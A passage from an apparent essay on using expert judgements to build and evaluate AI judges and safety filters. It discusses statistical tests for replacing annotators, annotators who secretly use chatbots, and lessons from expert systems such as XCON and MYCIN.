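4. Test whether the AI's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance for the time and money that the AI saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.
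5. Repeat this for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three psychiatrists and an AI judge label 100 replies. Compared with the first psychiatrist, the judge is closer to the other two on 8 replies, further away on 12, and tied on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.88 and the psychiatrist's is 0.92. The allowance of 0.2 lowers the share the judge has to exceed to 0.72. The judge exceeds it by 0.16, about three and a half times the standard error, so it succeeds, but it would fail without the allowance.

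The allowance sets how much worse the labels may be in exchange for a lower price. Some loss of quality is easy to defend when sorting restaurant reviews. A developer who screens for suicide risk might reasonably allow none, and would then need a larger sample to show that the AI judge is as good as a psychiatrist.

Rare labels are a more serious problem. The two psychiatrists in the earlier example each called 5 per cent of replies unsafe and agreed with each other on 94 per cent. An AI judge that called every reply safe would agree with each of them on 95 per cent. If a third psychiatrist labelled as they did, this useless judge would easily pass the basic test. The developer can prevent this by choosing a sample in which about half the replies are unsafe, or by giving the rare label more weight.

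For safety labels, I would add two conditions. The developer should keep a separate count of the dangerous replies that the judge approves, because one of these matters more than several false alarms. The sample should also include some replies with a known fault, such as a lethal dose or a disconnected helpline number, because otherwise any mistakes the psychiatrists share will be counted as correct. Even then, a pass applies only to that judge, those instructions and that kind of reply, so a new model or a change to the rubric requires a new test.

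### Annotators who secretly use AI

Every test of this kind assumes that people produced the human labels themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. The researchers used keystroke data and a classifier that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. In a later experiment on Prolific, members of the same group estimated the share at about 30 per cent. The share fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and made copying and pasting harder.

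Those figures come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Choosing between two replies takes a few clicks, so annotators gain less by cheating, but a detector also has no text to examine. Specialists may be more scrupulous than crowdworkers, or they may value their time more. Annotators paid a fixed fee per batch earn more per hour if they finish faster, so a doctor who has to write 15 criteria and a model answer has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot for a draft. The estimates are also from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots every day.

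When clinicians edit model drafts that the developer supplied, the developer knows where the text came from and can count their changes. If experts use a model secretly, the developer pays for their judgement but may receive model output that it could have generated itself for a fraction of a cent.

The loss of independence is harder to see than the loss of money. Suppose three psychiatrists and a model each judge 75 per cent of replies correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If no psychiatrist copies the model, any two psychiatrists agree on 62.5 per cent of replies, and the majority is right on 84.4 per cent. If each psychiatrist secretly copies the model's label on a random 30 per cent of replies, agreement rises to 65.9 per cent, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 82 per cent. The developer sees only the rise in agreement and mistakes it for an improvement in the labels.

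The effect on a test of AI judges is worse. The model now matches each psychiatrist on 73.8 per cent of replies, because it always agrees with the labels they copied from it. It appears to agree with the psychiatrists much more than they agree with one another, although it is no more accurate than any of them. With enough copying, a model could pass the test for replacing annotators because many of their labels were its own.

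To detect chatbot use, a developer can look for annotators whose labels match one model's far more often than their colleagues', or include items on which popular models are known to give the same wrong answer. An honest expert may make the same error, so one match is not proof, but a long run of them is suspicious. Watching every annotator at work would be expensive, but the 100 or so replies used to test a judge are few enough for psychiatrists to label under supervision, without access to a chatbot.

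## Does the experience of expert systems carry over to preference and safety judgements?

A psychiatrist who labels chatbot replies and a specialist who helped build an expert system in 1980 both turn professional judgement into something a machine can use, but they do it in quite different ways.

| | Expert systems | Preference and safety judgements |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert supplies | Rules, facts and the strength of evidence | Choices, ratings, model answers and criteria |
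| Unit the developer pays for | Months of an expert's time | A label, a batch or an hour |
| Who mediates | A knowledge engineer | Whoever writes the instructions, and then the training process |
| Experts consulted | Often one | Usually one to five per item, and up to thousands per project |
| How conflicts end | One expert decides, or the experts settle it beforehand | A vote, an average, a filter or a written policy |
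| How errors come to light | Someone runs test cases and traces the rules | Agreement statistics, repeat labels and audits |
| Who maintains the result | Engineers, or the experts themselves with ripple-down rules | The developer, by relabelling, rewriting policies and retraining |

Errors were easier to trace in an expert system than in a chatbot trained on expert labels. XCON, originally called R1, checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts of each computer fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe in *Expert Systems* how a group at the company sorted reported problems into five types: a wrong description of a component, wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, wrong input, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. For each of the first four, a particular person had to find the right information and change the system.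 A developer whose chatbot gives a bad reply can rarely trace it to one psychiatrist's label, because training mixes the effects of thousands of labels.

### What experts leave out

Experts still can't describe everything they know. Patel and Shortliffe (2014), in *Human-Intensive Techniques*, explain that experienced people compress familiar procedures into rules of thumb and skip steps when they describe their work. Expert radiologists, for example, form an impression of an X-ray at a glance and then search for findings that don't fit it. Compton's group had noticed that experts justify a conclusion instead of explaining how they reached it. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, treats this as part of the nature of expertise, not a shortcoming of the expert.

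If that is right, examples of expert behaviour should contain knowledge that interviews miss. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using 700 tutoring conversations. Each ended with a child's mistake, such as answering 99 for 6 × 9 + 2, and came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o read examples and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared these steps with a three-step framework from earlier interviews with expert tutors.

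GPT-4o then wrote new replies using each set of steps. In a second study, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote replies, most after learning one of the sets. In both studies, the steps inferred from experts' replies produced better results than the framework from the interviews.

The comparison somewhat favours the inferred steps. GPT-4o both inferred the steps and scored the replies for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Cho and colleagues found that the inferred steps mainly captured how experts communicate, which two of the three scores reward. They also list a flexible format among the conditions for success, so part of the advantage may come from not having to fit the advice into three steps. Human tutors checked the scoring criteria on 40 conversations. The average of six tutors' ratings had a reliability of about 0.8, which implies only about 0.4 for a single tutor.

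Even so, the experiment supports using labels and worked answers alongside interviews. Experts' stated reasons can still be useful. In the tutoring study by He and colleagues, the best codebook came from experts who labelled difficult cases and gave their reasons. A reason can misdescribe how the expert reached a judgement and still be a good guide to the next similar case, which is roughly what Richards would predict.

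### Maintenance

XCON grew from about 700 rules to 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years to develop after the prototype. At 2,000 hours a year, that is at least 40 hours for each of the 2,500 or so added rules, including all the engineering. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of those rules refined what the program already did. Another 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 per cent extended the program to tasks such as laying out cables. Perfect interviews at the start could therefore have prevented at most half of these additions, because the rest came from changes in what the company sold and wanted.

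Medical knowledge also goes out of date. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980), a chapter on MYCIN's advice about doses, notes that the program needed continual updates as journals reported new uses and side effects of drugs. For instance, doctors had come to prefer nafcillin to methicillin for staphylococcal infections after reports of kidney inflammation.

Safety labels go out of date for similar reasons. Slang changes, companies revise their policies, and new models make new kinds of mistake. Suppose psychiatrists have labelled 10,000 replies for a developer, which then decides that its chatbot no longer has to say it is an AI. If the psychiatrists gave each reply one overall mark, someone has to reread them all to find the marks that depended on the old policy, which takes 833 hours at five minutes each. If they answered a separate question about the disclaimer, a program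 can recalculate the labels in seconds without more expert time, though the developer still has to retrain the model.

XCON was useful despite its high upkeep. It configured more than 97 per cent of orders for one family of computers, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. The experience of expert systems is therefore a reason to budget for maintenance, but a poor argument against collecting expert judgements.

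### What language models change

Bobrow and colleagues advised developers to avoid problems that required common sense, an understanding of English or an understanding of human intentions. Interpreting the message from the man in long sleeves requires all three. An expert system in 1986 would have needed rules about summer clothing, privacy and evasive answers before a psychiatrist could add anything from her own field. A language model has already learned a great deal about these subjects from text, so developers are largely spared the expense of writing those rules.

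*BC Protocol* (2026) describes a method in which two experts talk through a problem and their reasoning becomes training data. It presents the method as a revival of knowledge engineering, which it says originally failed to scale because experts' judgement had to be forced into IF-THEN rules and because the resulting programs broke down in open-ended situations. It says experts can now speak naturally, and a language model can learn from what they say.

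That removes a translation step and may save a knowledge engineer a lot of time. However, a dialogue still contains only what the experts can put into words. If Richards is right, much of the dialogue will be justification in longer sentences.

Language models' broad knowledge also leaves gaps in specialist work. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) describes an agent whose developers interviewed experts, one of them in visualisation. The developers turned definite rules into code and put looser principles, such as when to use dashed lines, into the model's instructions. Code alone lacked analytical insight, and the language model alone produced output unsuited to the field. In the tutoring experiment, too, GPT-4o's general knowledge of teaching was not enough, and the benefit depended on the model having seen experts' replies.

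Anyone can read a rule to see which cases it covers, but it is harder to assess how a trained model will generalise. The pathologist's rule about Zocor affected only the reports that reached one place in the program. A model trained on the sleeves example might also respond well to a user who has suddenly stopped swimming, which no rule about sleeves would cover. But it might have learned to prefer long replies, as Wu's reward models did. A developer has to test the model to find out, and the tests also need expert judgements.

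An expert who labels an example only has to make a judgement, but somebody still has to define what is being judged. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the difficult work of putting the standard into words fell to the people who wrote the scale, not to the psychiatrists who used it. The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries at least partly because the scale's descriptions left open how much a missing disclaimer mattered.

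### One expert or several

Trice and Davis (1989), in *Consensus Knowledge Acquisition*, found it curious that developers still relied on one expert when everyone accepted that expertise in organisations is spread among many people. Developers faced with several experts usually avoided building the system, let one expert act as "knowledge czar" with the final word, or told the experts to reach agreement without help. The abstract of LeClair's *Interactive learning* likewise describes the usual approach as eliminating conflict before building the knowledge base. LeClair proposed instead to keep the conflicting experts and use them to form new rules.

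Expert-system projects had sensible reasons to begin with one expert. They needed someone who cared about the result and could give the project much of their time. One expert could work through several examples from beginning to end, which gave the engineer a single vocabulary and style of reasoning. If two experts disagreed, their rules could lead the program to different conclusions about the same case.

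Mittal and Dym (1985), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts*, warned that relying on a single expert made it hard to judge whether a task was suitable for an expert system and to get all the detail it required. For example, the developers of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements of tilted rock layers in oil wells, learned late in the project that their expert worked very differently from many of his colleagues. Bobrow and colleagues therefore recommended starting with one expert, then watching others solve the same cases while it was still early enough to change course.

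Extra experts sometimes fill gaps in each other's knowledge without disagreeing. When Xerox built Pride, a program for designing the part of a copier that moves the paper, some engineers could produce plausible designs but could not analyse them, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' work. The project kept two consulting experts throughout, one for design and one for analysis. A majority vote would have been a poor way to combine their advice, since each knew things the other didn't.

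Trice and Davis objected to voting and averaging more generally. Averaging makes sense only if experts' errors are random, and it combines the answers before anyone has looked at the reasoning. Two experts may disagree only because they use different vocabulary or assumptions, and the disagreement disappears once they notice this. Experts may also refuse to take responsibility for a result they had no chance to discuss.

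Their alternative was CARTER, a prototype that compared two experts' finished sets of rules and suggested repairs. In their example, Kevin and Mary have each written rules for choosing a wine to go with dinner. CARTER looks for four kinds of difference, in this order:

1. They aim at different answers, such as a grape alone or a grape and a vintage.
2. They use different words for the same thing, such as "body" and "robustness".
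3. They connect ideas differently. One starts from how spicy the meal is, the other from whether it is meat or fish.
4. They reason from the same facts to different conclusions. Turkey means white wine to one and rosé to the other.

Kevin's rules end in a wine region and Mary's in a wine name, but CARTER suggests matching Mary's "wine name" with Kevin's "wine grape", an earlier step in his reasoning, because the two share eight values and depend on three of the same attributes. Kevin and Mary can accept this suggestion, choose another or leave their rules unchanged. The process repeats until their rules match or they can find nothing more to agree on.

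Psychiatrists A and C could work through their disagreement in the same order. They would first check whether they were rating the same thing, safety for the user or overall quality, then check whether they read a 2 on the boundaries scale in the same way, and only then discuss whether a chatbot must always say it is an AI. A developer who averages their marks would not learn which of these they disagreed on.

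CARTER would not help much with a deep dispute, though. Trice and Davis assumed that the two experts had equal influence, a shared frame of reference and no conflicting interests, and that each had already written a complete set of rules. They expected a combined knowledge base to be better than either original but acknowledged that it might be worse. Expert-system developers mostly kept disagreement out of their programs, so their experience is more useful for finding questions to ask about disagreement than for finding proven methods of resolving it.

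### How specialists judged MYCIN and one another

MYCIN's developers could not avoid disagreement among specialists when they evaluated the program's advice. Their earlier test on blood infections was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) designed a blinded test on meningitis.

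A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or what information it held on meningitis chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital. They included at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial infection, and between one and three viral ones. The team ran the unmodified program on a written summary of each case. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same summaries, with any reference books they wanted and no time limit. The treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case.

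Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case, they first wrote down their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the evaluators did not know that one came from a computer. They made 800 ratings in all.

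| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable", of 80 | Cases in which at least five of eight evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
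| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but on average only 55.5 per cent of the faculty specialists' prescriptions were accepted, even though the evaluators could accept treatments they would not have chosen themselves. Three of the five faculty specialists would have qualified as evaluators. A program that perfectly copied an average Stanford specialist would have scored about 55 per cent, and a developer who required 90 per cent would have rejected every human in the study.

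In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four evaluators. The other four rejected that choice and would have added a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. With that split, only 12 of the 28 pairs of evaluators agree. Neither side had obviously made a mistake. They differed over how much to guard against being wrong, and the laboratory result could not settle that, because a precaution may be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Psychiatrists who disagree about whether to ask the man in long sleeves a direct question may be in the same position.

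The ranking also depends on how the ratings are counted. The treating doctors received fewer favourable ratings than the first faculty specialist, but a majority of evaluators approved the doctors' treatment in seven cases and the specialist's in five.

Higher ratings also did not always mean more effective treatment. The fifth faculty specialist never missed a treatable organism but received fewer favourable ratings than the resident, who missed one. The treating doctors never missed one either, partly because they prescribed so many drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough. A test that counted only missed infections would have given these doctors a perfect score despite the overprescribing, just as a test that counts only missed suicide risk would give a perfect score to a chatbot that sends everybody to a crisis line.

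MYCIN's lead over the human specialists is weak evidence that it was better than them. Each case was worth ten percentage points, so MYCIN's score would have fallen to 55 per cent if all eight evaluators had rejected just one of the treatments they had all accepted. The differences among the ten prescribers' scores were statistically significant overall, but the student's low score may account for much of that. The cases were chosen to be hard, and Yu and colleagues, several of whom had developed MYCIN, expected more agreement on routine ones.

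The design of expert-system evaluations carries over better than their scores. A developer who asks clinicians to grade a chatbot can include replies by other clinicians, as CounselBench did with answers from human therapists, and hide the source of each reply. A 40 per cent rejection rate for the chatbot's replies means something quite different if the graders also reject 40 per cent of their colleagues' replies.

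### Is writing a rubric knowledge engineering?

In practice, much of what experts leave unstated can be written down. Before programming Pride, an expert system for designing paper transports, its team wrote a document of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, that set out how experts did the work. After the experts corrected it, the knowledge engineers solved new design problems by following the document exactly, which exposed steps that the experts had been applying without mentioning them. A developer can find gaps in a draft rubric in the same way, but much faster, by giving it to an AI judge and studying the judge's mistakes.

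*KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice the real problem in a piece of professional work, sets 20 written constraints for drafting criteria. At least three language models independently draft each rubric, using notes on the correct answer and the errors a weak response is likely to contain. If a response with those errors would still pass the mandatory criteria, the rubric is too easy. This check is similar to the way expert-system builders ran their rules on test cases.

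Some structures from expert systems have also returned. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) stores past questions and rubrics in a network that links each criterion to the concepts and questions it came from, then reuses them to write rubrics for new questions. On two tests, its rubrics were closer to expert-written ones than those from earlier automatic methods. Nobody can directly compute whether a reply satisfies a long description in ordinary English, so *ExecRubrics* (2026) turns criteria into checks that a computer can execute, much like the rules in an expert system.

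Without such checks, a rubric can stay vaguer than a rule. The expert saves the time of defining "responds without blame", but the score then depends on how the AI judge interprets the phrase. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a rubric's wording, layout and requested answer format can all affect the scores. Changing the judge can therefore create maintenance work even if the experts' standard has not changed.

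Developers also use language models to imitate groups of experts. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria in different roles, such as a linguist and an AI researcher, and then merges them into one list without repetition. This resembles a consensus knowledge base, but no experts met to agree on it. In preliminary work, He and colleagues found that labels depended more on which model was used than on which expert it was told to imitate. Several roles played by one model may therefore be far less independent than several specialists. Using models from different companies, as *KWBench* does, seems safer, although those models can also miss the same things.

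Bobrow and colleagues described how knowledge engineers, after working with experts for a long time, sometimes believed they had become experts themselves. People who write rubrics for a living can make the same mistake, and a fluent draft from a model makes it more likely.

### Old interview methods and AI interviewers

The codebook study by He and colleagues came close to comparing the old elicitation methods on one task. Its general questions about each label resemble a structured interview. Its other approach, in which experts label disputed cases and give reasons, combines the older methods of tough cases and correction in context. The second approach did better, but this was one project with its own experts, so the ranking might differ elsewhere. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) examines whether the comments experts write on a text could serve the same purpose.

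*Intanify AI Platform* (2025) reports measured time savings from a system for auditing companies' intellectual property. Its knowledge engineers alternated between rules and past cases, and asked experts what difference between two cases justified a much better outcome for one of them. This reduced the work on a knowledge base to three days. When the team sent experts a draft based on the published literature, the time fell to two days, and to one day for an especially quick expert. The experts often changed the drafts significantly, as Hoffman's interpreter did with his list. These are a company's figures for its own product, and the time savings do not show that the faster knowledge bases were as good.

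Language models can also conduct the interviews. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a chatbot that interviews people about what they need from new software, and compared its mistakes with those of human interviewers in an earlier study. Raters judged its communication skills slightly better than the humans', and about half of its questions depended strongly on previous answers. But a psychiatrist's unspoken reaction to a message is harder to draw out than a customer's software needs, which the customer is usually trying to state.

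An interviewer should also recognise whether the person knows the subject. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes a system that estimates people's expertise from their answers and adjusts the depth of its questions. It interviewed 246 people about language models. Of the 194 who did not call themselves novices, it gave 150 (77 per cent) the same level they had given themselves. Self-description is a weak standard, however, because confident amateurs might convince both themselves and the system that they are experts. The non-experts who built plausible knowledge bases for Burton and colleagues show that common sense can pass for expertise.

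An AI interviewer can also leave out an important question. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) compared a model's questions with people's for a study of how an expert makes a decision. The two sets were broadly comparable, but the model's question about potential partners was so general that it missed something a specialist would have included. An expert therefore has to review the questions before the interview, and the cost should include that time. A good trial would have a human and an AI interview the same psychiatrists on different topics, count the new informative statements per minute, and check whether those statements improved anything.

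### Expert hours per point

It makes little sense to compare the time spent on a rule with the time spent on a label, because neither measures how many new cases the system handles correctly as a result. A rule in XCON took at least 40 hours of work of all kinds and a ripple-down rule took 77 seconds of a pathologist's time, while a safety label might take three minutes. One rule may cover thousands of orders or almost none. A label directly covers one reply, and its wider effect depends on the model and on the labels it already has. If it already has a thousand labels on obviously safe replies, another is quick to produce but adds almost nothing.

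A fairer measure divides the time by the result:

expert hours per point = all expert hours ÷ (score afterwards − score before)

The hours should include writing, checking, discussion, rejected work and maintenance over a stated period. Both scores must come from the same test, on items the experts did not see while writing rules or labels. For preference judgements, the score could be the share of comparisons in which the system ranks the preferred reply higher, which is how *ExecRubrics* measures a rubric. For a safety filter, it could be the share of unsafe replies caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

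Suppose a filter catches 60 per cent of unsafe replies. One developer has psychiatrists spend 100 hours on 1,200 labels, which raises the figure to 70 per cent, at 10 hours per percentage point. Another developer starts with the same filter and has a psychiatrist spend 30 hours on a written policy, which raises the figure to 66 per cent, at 5 hours per point. So far, the policy has produced more improvement per hour. But if another 30 hours of writing would add only one point, and labelling would still add one for every 15 hours, the second developer should switch to labelling. A single average can mislead because the better method depends on the starting point.

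Measuring from the starting score also credits people only with the improvement they add. An expert system started with nothing, so its experts and engineers could claim every point. A language model may already catch most unsafe replies before a psychiatrist does any work. Her hours per point may then look high, because the model already handles the easy cases and the developer needed her for the hard ones that remain.

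The comparison in the study by He and colleagues depends on which expert hours are counted. Two experts met weekly for six months, which is at least 52 expert hours if each meeting lasted an hour. The rival method started from the same early codebook, took a few expert hours and ended 7.1 points higher, so it needed less expert time per point gained, whatever the starting score. However, the experts who gave those few hours already knew the task, and the six months of meetings had also produced the labels for the test. A new project would need additional expert time to learn the task and label a test set.

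The test needs to be large. If it contains only 100 unsafe replies, a gain of six points could easily be luck. Its designers also have to state whose judgement counts as correct. If Psychiatrist A's labels are the answer key, a system scores higher by agreeing with A, and an hour of C's time may appear to make the system worse.
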